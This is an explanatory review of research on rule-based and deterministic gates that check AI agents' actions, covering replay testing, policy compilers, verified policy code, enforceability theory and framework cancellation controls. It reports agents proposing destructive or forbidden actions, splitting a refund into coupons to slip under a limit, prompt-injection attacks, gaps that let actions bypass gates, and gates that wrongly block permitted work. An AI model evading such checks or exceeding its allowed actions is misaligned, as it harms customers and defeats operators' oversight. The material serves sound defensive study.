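A company that wants to lower its refund cap from $500 to $200 can first run last month's refund calls through the new rule. This shows, without risking any money, how many wrong refunds the rule would have stopped and how many correct ones it would have held up. It requires a gate that gives the same decision whenever it gets the same inputs.

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a gate whose decision *d* is a fixed function of the proposed action *A*, the policy *P* and the state of the system *S*:

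*d* = *f*(*A*, *P*, *S*).

Before deciding, the gate puts the action into a standard form, much as SymTrace does with requests. It records a hash of the action, the policy's version, a hash of the state and the decision. In Fatmi's example, an agent proposes to send an email and the gate defers the decision to a person. Replaying the same inputs gives the same decision, but a tighter policy or a changed state leads to a denial. Since nobody can recover the state from its hash, the company also has to keep whatever facts the rule used.

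In Fatmi's own tests on a single workstation, the median decision took 2.2 milliseconds, and 10,000 repetitions of the determinism test all produced the same hash. At that speed, a company could retest a month of refunds in seconds or minutes. The tests don't measure whether the decisions were good, which depends on the policy.

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) uses the same idea to compare many settings of a gate. The gate assigns each risky action a reserve, a cautious estimate of what it might cost, and subtracts it from a budget. If the reserve exceeds the remaining budget, the gate replaces the action with something safer, such as a draft for a person to approve. Chen collected 360 runs from three models on database tasks without a gate, then replayed the proposed actions under different budgets.

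With a budget of 6,250 units, the gate allowed no destructive actions, such as deleting a table. With 6,500, destructive actions went ahead in 53% of the runs, and the average loss, by the study's measure, rose from $227 to $947. The models' proposals were identical under both budgets, so they can't explain the jump, assuming the gate is deterministic. Chen had tested the gate's components for determinism but had not yet run the planned test of the whole system.

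Replay can't show how the agent would have reacted to a different decision, because each proposal depends on what happened before it. When the old gate allowed the $8,841 refund, the model read "success" and wrote to the customer. If the new gate refuses the refund, that recorded message no longer fits. A live agent might correct the amount to $40, stop after apologising, or look for another way to pay $8,841. If everything before the first changed decision was the same, the comparison is sound up to and including that decision, but no further, because the agent made every later recorded proposal after receiving the old gate's answer.

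Chen's replay of 60 public customer-service traces from τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that talk to simulated users, shows this limitation. One version of the gate downgraded risky actions, and another sent the most serious ones to a person. Both gave the same loss figures because no such person was involved in the original runs, so the traces can't show what would have happened if an action had been sent to one.

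Chen therefore also ran the three models live, five times for each setting, and counted how many more risky proposals each made after its first refusal. On a task that invited the agent to delete a table, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 2.0 further proposals and GPT-4.1-mini 1.0. On a task about deleting old rows, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 1.2 and GPT-4.1-mini 2.4. Five runs are too few for precise rates, but models clearly react differently to refusals, and their reactions also depend on the task.

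Whether a rule works can depend on how the agent reacts to it. In one of Chen's handmade attacks, an early version of the gate blocked a $500 refund but let through ten $50 coupons, because each coupon fell below the limit for a single payment. A later version added up related payments and blocked them. If the old agent never had a reason to split a refund, its traces contain no split refunds, and replay would overstate how well the early version works. A company should use replay to estimate how often a new rule will interrupt the agent, then test how the agent reacts by running it live in a sandbox.

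### Turning a successful run into a procedure

Many agent tasks hardly change from one day to the next, so it is wasteful to have a model work out the steps each time. *Get Experience from Practice* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes AgentRR, which records a successful run, summarises it as an "experience" and uses that to guide later runs. A low-level experience lists exact actions, such as which button to press. It is fast to follow but fails if the page layout changes. A high-level experience describes only the plan, and a model, possibly a small local one, works out the actions during the run.

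The freedom to adapt brings back some of the risk that replay removed. Feng and colleagues therefore attach check functions to each experience to verify details such as the order of steps and the values of arguments. For instance, an agent that handles orders must not pay before the user has confirmed. A check can be ordinary code or a written description that another model applies. Feng and colleagues want people to audit the checks because safety during replay depends on them. This could work well if the checks are much simpler than the agent, but someone still has to think of the right ones.

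The LOOP Skill Engine goes further and removes the model from later runs. Wang, Yu and colleagues (*Good to Go*, 2026) designed it for tasks that repeat on a schedule, such as logging the weather in Beijing every half hour. On the first run, a model gets the time, calls a weather script and writes the result to a file. The engine records these tool calls and replaces the values that will change, such as the time and the weather report, with placeholders. After that, an ordinary program repeats the steps and fills in the new values.

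The paper's title promises 99% success and 99% lower token usage. Wang and colleagues report no experiment that counts successes and failures over a set of tasks, so the first figure has no visible basis. What they do report is narrower:

- **Repeatability:** they replayed one skill 100 times and got the same sequence of tools each time. The sequence contains no branches, so it could hardly have come out differently.
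- **Speed:** a three-step weather task took 0.9 seconds on average, compared with 7.8 seconds when a model ran it.
- **Cost:** the savings range from 93% for a daily task to 99.98% for one that runs every five minutes. Every row of the cost table assumes exactly 500 tokens per ordinary run and 1,050 for the recording, so the figures look like arithmetic from two constants.

They argue that success will be high because the model is the only source of randomness. If a model gets a task right with probability *p*, the chance that *K* independent runs are all right is *p*ᴷ, which shrinks quickly as *K* grows. With one recording and *K* − 1 perfect replays, it stays at *p*. But the chance that all *K* runs are wrong also rises, from (1 − *p*)ᴷ to 1 − *p*. With *p* = 0.9, one recording in ten would be wrong, and the engine would repeat the mistake on every run.

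The engine's safeguards might not catch this. Before accepting a recording, the engine checks that the run contains at least one file-writing step, no error words in the results and no calls to a file-editing tool that replays unreliably. A recording that logs the weather for the wrong city passes all of these checks. The engine doesn't check the outputs of later runs either, so if the weather service changes its format, the log may fill with nonsense. That is tolerable for a weather log, but a company replaying refunds would also need a gate on every payment.

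### Being consistent and being right

An agent that still uses a model can also make the same mistake every time. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) introduced the Determinism-Faithfulness Assurance Harness (DFAH), which treats repeatability and evidence support as separate properties. Repeatability is whether the agent reaches the same decision, or takes the same steps, when given the same case again. Evidence support is the share of claims in the agent's explanation that the retrieved data back up. A bank needs both when it has to justify a flagged transaction to a regulator.

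Khatchadourian's follow-up, *DFAH-Bench* (2026), has the better data on repeatability. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each handled 100 invented cases three times, half of them suspicious transactions and half errors in financial data. Khatchadourian calls the repeats replays, but they are live reruns with fresh model calls. For each case, the score is the share of the three runs that match the most common result:

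| Model | Same decision | Same tools in the same order | Same tools, arguments and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.1% | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.2% | 66.9% | 45.0% |

With three runs, the score can't fall below 33%, so 45% is close to the minimum. The figures cover the 570 of 600 runs that belonged to cases with three complete records.

Some of the variation is trivial, because a differently worded reason for escalating a case counts as a different argument. In one case, though, the variation was not trivial because the evidence behind the decision changed. Claude Sonnet 5 used the same four tools in the same order in each run and always referred the case to a person. In two runs its search found a record of 50 earlier cases that had ended the same way, but in the third it used a different search term and found nothing.

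Agreement scores also fail to detect missing records. In a separate test, Khatchadourian deleted either the first tool call or every tool call from the record of each of 48 runs by two small models. Agreement stayed perfect because the same calls were missing every time. A check for required tools caught the deletions in only half of the records, since the other half came from tasks that required no tools. Comparing each record with a second one, made as soon as the tools finished, caught all the deletions. Teams that rely on agreement scores should therefore keep this second record.

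There is much less data on evidence support. The January version of *Replayable Financial Agents* reported that models with more repeatable outputs tended to be more faithful to the evidence, with a correlation of 0.45. Khatchadourian dropped this result from a later revision. The stored "faithfulness score" recorded only whether the agent's decision matched the expected label, so it didn't measure evidence support. In the revision, Khatchadourian recommends a new experiment in which independent assessors check claims against the data the agent retrieved.

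An automatic check would need a careful definition of support. The check in the January version looked for shared words, matching names and matching numbers. If the refund agent paid out $8,841 in every rerun, its agreement score would be perfect, and a search for matching numbers could also treat the amount as supported, because 8841 appears in the order record as the order number.

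## Rule-based checks before an action runs

A rule-based gate uses fixed code, not a language model, to decide whether an action may run, based on the proposed call and recorded facts. For example, it can compare a proposed refund with what the customer paid, which can catch a mix-up of the amount and the order number.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define such a gate as a function:

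*g*(tool name, arguments, current state) → {allow, reject}.

The function may read the database but not change it. Since it involves no model, the same call in the same state always gets the same answer. Fatmi's formula is similar but takes the policy as a separate input instead of including it in *g*.

### The refund rule as code

Suppose the company has added an order number to the refund tool's arguments, so that the gate can look up the order. The rule then takes a few lines:

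```
function check(tool, args, state):
    if tool is not "refund":
        return allow
    order = state.orders[args.order_id]
    if order does not exist:
        return reject("There is no such order.")
    if order.customer is not state.signed_in_customer:
        return reject("This order belongs to another customer.")
    left = order.amount_paid - order.amount_refunded
    if args.amount > left:
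        return reject("You can refund at most $" + left + " on this order.")
    return allow
```

The bad refund now goes like this:

1. The model replies with `refund(order_id=8841, amount=8841)`.
2. The program passes the call to the gate before it runs the tool.
3. The gate finds that the customer paid $40 and has had nothing back. Since 8,841 is more than 40, it rejects the call and gives the reason.
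4. The program skips the tool and sends the model the reason in place of a tool result.
5. The model can now propose `refund(order_id=8841, amount=40)`, which the gate allows.

The gate guarantees only that this call didn't pay out $8,841. The fifth step may not happen, because models react differently to refusals, as Chen's live runs showed.

The rule subtracts earlier refunds, so an agent can't get around it by splitting a large refund into small ones, as in Chen's coupon attack. To stop refunds to customers who aren't entitled to them, the company would have to add more facts, such as the delivery date and the return deadline.

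A real agent needs several such rules. In Reddy and colleagues' design, the program checks them in order and blocks the call at the first rejection. If a rule crashes, the call goes ahead, a choice known as failing open.

### An early rule language

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) proposes a small language for writing rules, so engineers don't have to write each one from scratch. Every rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a money transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the family, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the task, run a predefined action or have the agent's model reconsider.

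To test the language, they gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as installing untrusted software, and wrote rules for the categories by hand. By the paper's counts, the agent tried to run 422 programs and the rules flagged 333 of them. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so precision was about 83%. Most of the unflagged programs came from two categories in which the agent hadn't followed the risky instruction. Without those two categories, the rules flagged 91% of the programs, in line with the paper's claim of over 90%.

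On household robot tasks, the rules stopped every hazardous instruction, but success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a rule took one to three milliseconds. These are good results, but the researchers had the benchmark's descriptions of the risks when they wrote the rules, and a company would have to identify the risks itself.

### Blocking forbidden changes in an airline benchmark

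Reddy and colleagues found a case in which a gate made an agent safer and also helped it complete more tasks, although a gate might be expected to make an agent less useful. They used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a written policy. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), some tasks require the agent to make a correct change and others require it to refuse a forbidden one. A run counts as a success only if the final database is right and the agent meets the task's other requirements.

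The airline's tools, like the refund tool, carry out any well-formed call, even one the policy forbids. If the agent cancels a non-refundable booking, the tool returns no error. In 78% of the failures without gates, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported a problem.

Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates and ran 50 tasks five times each, with gpt-4o-mini as the agent. They then repeated the experiment with 15 new random seeds per task. The table also includes their test with a newer model and two negative controls, benchmarks in which they expected gates to make little difference:

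| Test | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, gpt-4o-mini, 5 trials per task | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| The 26 of those tasks in which a gate fired | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| The 24 in which no gate fired | 46.7% | 51.7% |
| Airline, gpt-4o-mini, 15 new trials per task | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| Airline, gpt-5.2, 5 trials per task | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Control: retail, 8 tasks | 62.5% | 57.8% |
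| Control: function calling, 200 entries | 52.5% | 51.0% |

The gain of 12.4 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 4.0 to 21.2. Most of it came from tasks in which a gate fired, as expected if the gates caused it. The gain of 5 points on the other tasks could be due to chance. The agent also became more consistent, getting 26% of tasks right in all five trials, up from 8%.

The replication makes it unlikely that the gain came from lucky random seeds, but it used the same 50 tasks. A test on tasks that nobody had looked at while writing the gates would be more convincing. Part of the gain may also come from the reasons in the rejection messages rather than the blocking itself. Reddy and colleagues didn't try stating the same rules more forcefully in the agent's instructions.

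Both controls support this explanation. The retail tools already reject most forbidden calls, so a gate mainly repeats their checks. The small loss in the retail test could be chance, and it came largely from a bug that made the gate block corrected calls. In the function-calling benchmark, the gate never fired.

The gates themselves varied greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues pooled the rejections from several runs and counted a rejection as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the blocked change:

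| Gate | What it blocks | Rejections | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a booking that doesn't qualify | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Read before write | Changing a record that the agent hasn't read | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage | Charging wrongly for bags or removing them | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The baggage gate almost always blocked a change that the agent was supposed to make. Like the cancellation gate, it is deterministic, so it repeats the same mistake every time. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the 12-point gain, and it was the only one of five candidate gates whose removal lowered success. But success fell by only 2 points, which is hard to reconcile with their claim, so the contribution of each gate remains uncertain.

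The cancellation gate does have a clear advantage when a customer lies. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gate handled this correctly in 16 of 16 trials, and those without it in at most one of 16. The gate uses the booking record, so the customer's false information doesn't affect the result.

OpenAI released gpt-4o-mini in July 2024 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, well before GPT-6 Astra. The GPT-5.2 result is also weaker evidence, since nobody has replicated it and its confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. The gates fired in 43 of GPT-5.2's 250 trials, so the newer model still attempted forbidden changes, though current models may attempt fewer.

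Another test on the same airline tasks supports the same conclusion. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), the agent's own model turned the policy document into 16 rules in a single call. The gate built from these rules rejected 33 calls in 24 runs and raised the success rate by 15 percentage points (interval 4 to 26).

### Compiling a written policy into rules

Writing rules by hand takes time, and someone has to update them when the policy changes. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that turns a policy document into rules before the agent starts work. It has four steps:

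1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model matches each clause to conditions from a fixed list and to the tools that the rule should guard. It does this five times, because its answers vary.
3. Another program repairs or rejects rules that can't work and keeps those on which enough of the five attempts agree.
4. The compiler writes out the surviving rules together with the policy sentences they came from.

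Each rule is one of two types, a forbidden rule or a precondition. A forbidden rule blocks a call while some condition holds. For example, the agent can't modify a booking while the fare is basic economy. A precondition blocks a call until its condition holds, such as the customer saying yes before the agent cancels a booking. When the relevant fact is missing, a forbidden rule lets the call through and a precondition blocks it, so the agent can modify a booking whose fare is unknown but can't cancel one without a recorded "yes". The compiler therefore generally uses preconditions for anything that needs permission.

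The gate uses only facts from tool results and the customer's own messages. If the refund agent writes "the customer has confirmed", that doesn't count as confirmation, so an attacker can't fake one just by convincing the agent that the customer gave it.

The gate also accepts a customer's "yes" for only one attempt at a change. A second attempt needs a new "yes", even if the first one failed. In one recorded run, a booking failed because of a formatting error, and the agent retried without asking the customer again. The gate blocked the retry, and the agent passed the customer to a human instead of asking for confirmation. The rule makes sense for payments, where a retry could charge someone twice, but here it led the agent to abandon a booking over a formatting error.

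The compiler's third step was essential. Yu and colleagues found structural defects in 29 of the 79 candidate airline rules and 7 of the 53 candidate retail rules. One retail rule required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, including the two tools that identify customers, so enforcing it would have made every task impossible. In a separate test with all the checks turned off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

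The final sets contained 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. Yu and colleagues measured the effect of these rules by applying separate, hand-written rules to the recorded runs. With Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model small enough for a company to run itself, the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for retail. Airline task success rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, though the difference could be due to chance. The improvement was clearer in the share of tasks the agent got right two, three or four times in a row. Retail task success hardly changed.

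An agent can succeed more often while getting less work done. With the gate, Llama 3.3 70B's success rate on airline tasks rose from 22.8% to 46.8%, but the agent made only 28 changes in 250 runs, down from 413. About 117 of the gated runs succeeded, so at least 89 succeeded without changing anything. This is possible because the right answer to many airline tasks is to refuse. The gate clearly prevented harm, but the success rate is weak evidence of whether customers with valid requests got what they needed. The same caution applies to the results from Reddy and colleagues, who used the same benchmark.

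Yu and colleagues also tested the gate against prompt injection in AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. There they wrote the policies themselves. One of the main rules allows a payment or message only to a recipient whom the user named, or, for payments, one in the account's history. The results depended heavily on the kind of work:

| Tasks | Attacks that succeeded, without → with gate | Normal tasks completed, without → with gate |
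|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Slack messaging | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |

In the messaging tasks, users often ask the agent to act on something it has to find first, such as a link in a colleague's message. The rule can't distinguish such a link from one an attacker planted, so it blocks both. This stops most of the agent's work, so a company could hardly use such a gate. The zero for banking also has a limit, because in 8 of 288 attacks the agent sent an unwanted payment to someone already in the account's history, which the rule allows.

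The NOMOS paper prints every rule that the gate enforced, so outsiders can judge the rules. But the experiments are hard for them to repeat because the company behind NOMOS hasn't released the program.

### Generating policy code and proving it correct

NOMOS can express only the conditions on its list. VeriGuard, which Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, developed at Google, has a language model write the policy as a Python function, so a rule can contain any logic that the code can express. The model also writes a contract for the function, consisting of preconditions that must hold before it runs and postconditions that must hold afterwards. (These aren't the same as NOMOS's preconditions, which govern the agent's calls.)

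The system first looks for ambiguities in the request and resolves them, with the user's help if available. It then generates tests and revises the code until they pass or it reaches a limit on attempts. Finally, Nagini, a program that verifies Python code, tries to prove

{C_pre} *p* {C_post},

which means that if the preconditions C_pre hold when the policy function *p* starts, the postconditions C_post hold when it ends. Tests cover only particular inputs, but a proof covers every input that meets the preconditions. If the proof fails, the model gets the error and revises the code or the contract.

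The proof doesn't cover the values that the function receives. While the agent is working, a language model reads the agent's input and output and fills in the function's arguments. For example, a policy function may correctly check a refund against the amount paid, but if the model mistakenly enters 8841 from the order record as the amount paid, the function compares a refund of $8,841 with a payment of $8,841 and wrongly allows it. VeriGuard is therefore partly a rule-based gate and partly a model-based one. The contract may also be wrong, because a model wrote it. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a person has to check that it matches what the user wanted.

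On Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks on agents, VeriGuard reduced the average attack success rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 51.9% to zero, while task success rose from 42.1% to 63.3%. A simpler defence, in which a model judged directly whether each action met the policy, also stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 40.2% of its tasks. On a benchmark of hospital access requests, VeriGuard classified every request correctly. On a set of web tasks, it caught 99% of forbidden actions with GPT-4o, but 8.7% of its blocks were wrong.

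These results don't show how much the proof contributes. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attack success reached zero before they added formal verification. A proof could still matter for rare inputs that the benchmark doesn't contain.

### Vague policies, wrong rules and missing facts

Some policies are too vague about what they forbid. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules from general safety guidelines. For a guideline against pouring liquids where this could cause harm, o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. When the researchers gave o1 examples of sensitive files, its rules were sometimes too narrow and protected only those files.

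Even a policy that looks clear can be read in two ways. The airline policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation before a change, but it doesn't specify whether one "yes" can cover three changes that the agent has just listed. Yu and colleagues' checker requires a separate "yes" for each, which gives a violation rate of 66.3% without a gate. If one "yes" is enough for all three, the rate is 36.8%. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge a sample of 159 calls, and it disagreed with the checker on 77. In 43 of those cases, the disagreement was about how to read the policy, mostly the confirmation clause. Someone at the company has to choose a reading before anyone can write the rule.

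A clear policy can still be compiled into a wrong rule. In a telecom test, the policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler produced a rule that blocked payment requests when the bill was overdue. The rule passed all the structural checks because it referred to real tools and conditions. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying runs recorded without a gate, where the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. The same test would probably have exposed the error in the baggage gate.

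Replay is less useful for finding rules that never fire. In AgentDojo, one early rule looked for an argument named `recipient`, but the email tool's argument is named `recipients`. The rule found nothing to check and let every email through. Comparing the rule with the tool's list of arguments revealed the error, and NOMOS now does this automatically.

The compiler can also miss a clause entirely. It produced candidate rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. More than half of the 40 retail violations that got past the gate broke two clauses that had no rule. Other clauses may depend on facts that no database holds, such as whether a customer's reason for cancelling is genuine. Fixed code can't check such facts, so a person or a model has to decide.

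### What the agent does after a rejection

A correct rejection may still leave the customer without help. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which never found an allowed alternative and failed all five trials.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) reports how often agents recover from a denied action by meeting the missing requirement and then making the call successfully. Agents recovered from 5.5% of denied actions when the gate only refused, and from 9.1% when it also explained what was missing. These rates are low partly because some denied actions have no permitted version. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions without explanations, and 144 for 104 actions with them. Overall task success was 68.9% without explanations and 70.9% with them, a small difference that could be due to chance.

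*Environment Steering* (2026) describes a gate that gives more specific help. When a call fails a rule, the gate returns that rule and the data the agent should take the arguments from, then checks the corrected call. For the refund, the message could state the limit and point the agent to the amount paid on order 8841.

Miculicich and colleagues compared several responses to a violation on Agent Security Bench:

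| Response | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Block the action | 0.0% | 38.1% |
| Stop only the offending tool call | 0.0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan, without blocking | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Explain, ask for a new plan and stop the offending call | 0.0% | 63.3% |

An explanation alone isn't enough, because the agent can ignore it. Combining the explanation with a block kept the attacks at zero and let the agent complete the most tasks. If the agent still makes the same rejected call two or three times, the program should probably pass the case to a person, since further attempts cost money and leave the customer waiting.

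## What a gate can guarantee

The baggage gate in the airline tests gave the same answer every time, and the answer was nearly always wrong. A useful guarantee must therefore cover both the harmful actions a gate stops and the harmless ones it allows. Ray (2026) defines a property for each in *What Can Be Enforced?* and works out when one gate can have both.

### Soundness and transparency

Ray separates the actions an agent proposes from effects, which are actions that have gone through and that the gate can't undo. A policy forbids certain sequences of effects. Before each action, the gate receives the effects so far, the proposed action and any scores from a judge model. It then allows the action, blocks it or substitutes another.

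A gate is sound if no series of proposals can lead to a forbidden sequence of effects. It is transparent if it never alters or blocks anything as long as the agent's proposals comply with the policy. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a gate that blocks everything is sound and one that allows everything is transparent.

Utility loss measures how far a gate falls short of transparency:

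*U*(*g*) = P(gate *g* alters the action | the action complies).

For a gate that can only allow or block, this is the false positive rate. The refund gate in the earlier table was neither transparent nor sound by these definitions.

Soundness doesn't make the policy sensible. A gate that enforces the flat $500 cap is sound, whatever mistaken refunds the cap allows.

### Which policies a gate can enforce

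Ray's running example is an assistant that sends emails and moves money under three policies. It may not email personal data to anyone outside an approved list, send any recipient more than a fixed amount of money per day, or send anything after the user withdraws access. Ordinary code can check the last two policies from recorded facts. The first requires judging whether an email contains personal data, which a model may get wrong.

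Suppose first that the gate has every fact it needs and that all the facts are correct. Ray proves that a gate can then be both sound and transparent if and only if the policy meets two conditions:

1. Every violation happens at some definite action, after which nothing can repair it. Computer scientists call such a policy a safety property.
2. The gate can work out, from the effects so far and the proposed action, whether this is such an action.

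The daily limit meets both. If the limit is $500 and the assistant has already sent someone $450, a further $60 would break the policy, and the gate can add up the amounts beforehand.

The rule "Every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation" fails the first condition. When the agent proposes a payment, the confirmation may still come, so a transparent gate has to allow the payment. If the confirmation never comes, the money has already gone. Making some decisions at random or substituting other actions doesn't help. The company can instead require the confirmation before the payment. That is a safety property, and NOMOS would write it as a precondition.

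Ray also asks whether a program can always tell in advance if a set of rules will ever block anything. This is impossible in general if the rules can raise and lower two counters and test whether they are zero. It becomes possible, though perhaps slow, if counters only go up, each test compares one counter with a fixed limit, and the rules meet some further restrictions. Spending caps, rate limits and bans after access is withdrawn all fit this narrower form, so a company would probably lose little by keeping to it.

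### When the judge makes mistakes

For the rule on personal data, a judge model gives each email a score, and the gate blocks emails that score at or above a threshold. Let β be the miss rate, the share of violations that the gate allows. Each β has a lowest achievable rate of false blocks, which Ray writes as roc(β). Combining judges or adding another layer of rules can't get below this limit unless it brings in new information.

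A gate with a positive miss rate isn't sound, and its misses add up over a run. If an agent proposes *H* violations and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

*R* = 1 − (1 − β)ᴴ.

If each of *H* proposals is a violation with probability *q*, it is

*R* = 1 − (1 − *q*β)ᴴ.

With a 5% miss rate and twenty steps, *R* is 64% when every proposal is a violation and about 9.5% when one in ten is. The same gate looks much safer with an agent that proposes fewer violations, so its record with one agent is a poor guide to its record with another.

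A company can't get soundness from such a judge, but it can aim for a bound. It chooses δ, the highest acceptable probability that a run contains a violation, and holds the miss rate at each step to δ/*H*. The chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the chances at each step, so it is at most δ even if the misses aren't independent. Ray sets the threshold with conformal calibration, a standard statistical method:

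1. Collect *n* known violations and have the judge score them.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Compute *k* = (*n* + 1)·δ/*H*, rounded down.
4. Use the *k*-th lowest score as the threshold, or block everything if *k* is 0.

A 5% bound requires at least 19 known violations for a single step and 399 for a twenty-step run. Ray tested 23 judge models on descriptions of 97 harmless tasks and 35 attacks from AgentDojo, using half the data for calibration. That left too few attacks for a 5% bound, so the method blocked everything for every judge, which satisfies the guarantee but is useless. At 10%, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attacks and blocked 78% of the harmless tasks. The test shows that meeting the guarantee can mean blocking most harmless tasks. It doesn't show how well judges work in practice, because they scored short descriptions instead of real tool calls.

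The bound holds on average over many runs and calibration sets, and only if the violations in live use resemble those in the calibration set. If someone deliberately alters the text that the judge reads, the bound rises to δ + *H*·η, where η is the most that such changes can add to the miss rate at any threshold. With *H* = 20 steps, an η of one percentage point adds 20 points to the bound, so calibration on ordinary violations doesn't make a gate secure against attackers.

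Blocking can also change what the agent proposes next. Of two agents that behave identically without a gate, one might stop after its first step is blocked, while the other proposes a new violation. A gate that must prevent every violation may need to block more of the second agent's actions, but no one can distinguish the agents using records of runs without a gate. Ray proves that, in general, the amount of blocking needed for a given level of safety can't be determined from judge scores and such records. Chen ran into the same problem when replaying old traces under new rules.

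Gates can also be tested live, as Ray did by running a small agent on 949 AgentDojo episodes with and without one. A gate using a judge with 3 billion parameters reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it stopped 78% of all calls, and task success fell from 25% to 18%. In a separate set of 389 paired runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. Ray takes the five as proof that the gate changed what the agent did, though ordinary variation between runs could explain some of them.

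### Why every effect must pass through the gate

All these results apply only to actions that reach the gate. Complete mediation is the condition that every action that can affect the outside world goes through the gate. If the refund agent also has a store-credit tool that isn't connected to the gate, the agent could give away $8,841 in credit even while the gate handles every refund perfectly.

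A short proof by Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, shows how much rests on this condition. Let *L* be the set of safe sequences of effects, *u* the effects so far and *x* the pending action. The proof needs four assumptions:

1. Every effect passes through a gate.
2. The gate checks and releases one action at a time, so *u* is always up to date.
3. The gate rejects *x* before it runs whenever *u* followed by *x* is not in *L*.
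4. A rejection, or a failure of the gate, really stops the action.

The sequence of effects *u* starts empty, which is safe. A blocked action leaves *u* unchanged, and a released action extends it to another safe sequence, so every later sequence is safe too. Without the first assumption, an effect can occur that the gate never compared with *L*. The gate's later decisions may then be wrong, because its record of *u* is incomplete. The second assumption matters when an agent works in parallel. If an order has $40 left to refund and the program checks two $40 refunds at once, both may pass.

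The gate also has to receive the right facts. In one of Ferrando's tests, an agent had to get approval for an incident before sending a report about it. When the gate received the incident's identifier, it blocked all six unsafe reports and allowed both safe ones. Without the identifier, it allowed one unsafe report because it accepted an approval for a different incident. When the gate received no approval records, it blocked both safe reports.

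### What happened when the operator said stop

Programmers usually build agents with a framework, a software library that runs the agent loop and offers controls for pausing or cancelling it. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested what these controls do. Their names and documentation suggest four things to an operator, although the frameworks don't formally promise them:

- While a run waits for approval, none of its actions that are subject to control take effect.
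- A rejected action never takes effect.
- When a run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
- Once the framework reports that a run has been cancelled or has timed out, nothing more takes effect.

Khan tested six frameworks with small programs that involved no model, so the results don't depend on any model's behaviour:

| Framework | A parallel action took effect during an approval pause | An action took effect twice after resuming | An action took effect after cancellation |
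|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes |
| CrewAI | No approval step before actions | Not tested | Yes |

The approval failures happen because frameworks can run several branches of a task in parallel, and an approval request pauses only its own branch. Suppose the agent proposes a refund and, in the same step, an email saying that the money is on its way. The refund waits for a person's approval, but the email goes out and can't be recalled if the person rejects the refund. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 parallel actions in the same step as the approval request took effect while it was pending. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions that depended on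 the approval.

The cancellation results depend partly on how the tool runs. In three of the Python frameworks, cancellation worked for one type of tool but not for tools running on a separate thread. Timeouts varied too. The OpenAI Agents SDK refuses to attach its own timeout to a tool it can't interrupt, which avoids offering a timeout it can't enforce.

It's less clear how often this matters in practice. Khan ran four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on three tasks chosen because they tended to produce the risky combination of calls. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The rate varied by model, from none of the runs with DeepSeek's model to 133 of 300 with GPT-4o. On ordinary τ-bench tasks, GPT-4o and Claude mostly made changes one at a time. None of the 71 groups of calls that included a controlled action combined it with a harmless lookup, though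 GPT-4o proposed several changes together in 9 of its 52 groups. Today's leading models are newer and may have different rates, but an operator shouldn't have to rely on a model making changes one at a time.

### What SoundGate adds

Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that a tool must ask before it acts. Each request gives the run, a key that identifies the action, and whether a person must approve it. SoundGate then checks, in this order:

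1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this action, it refuses the request as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

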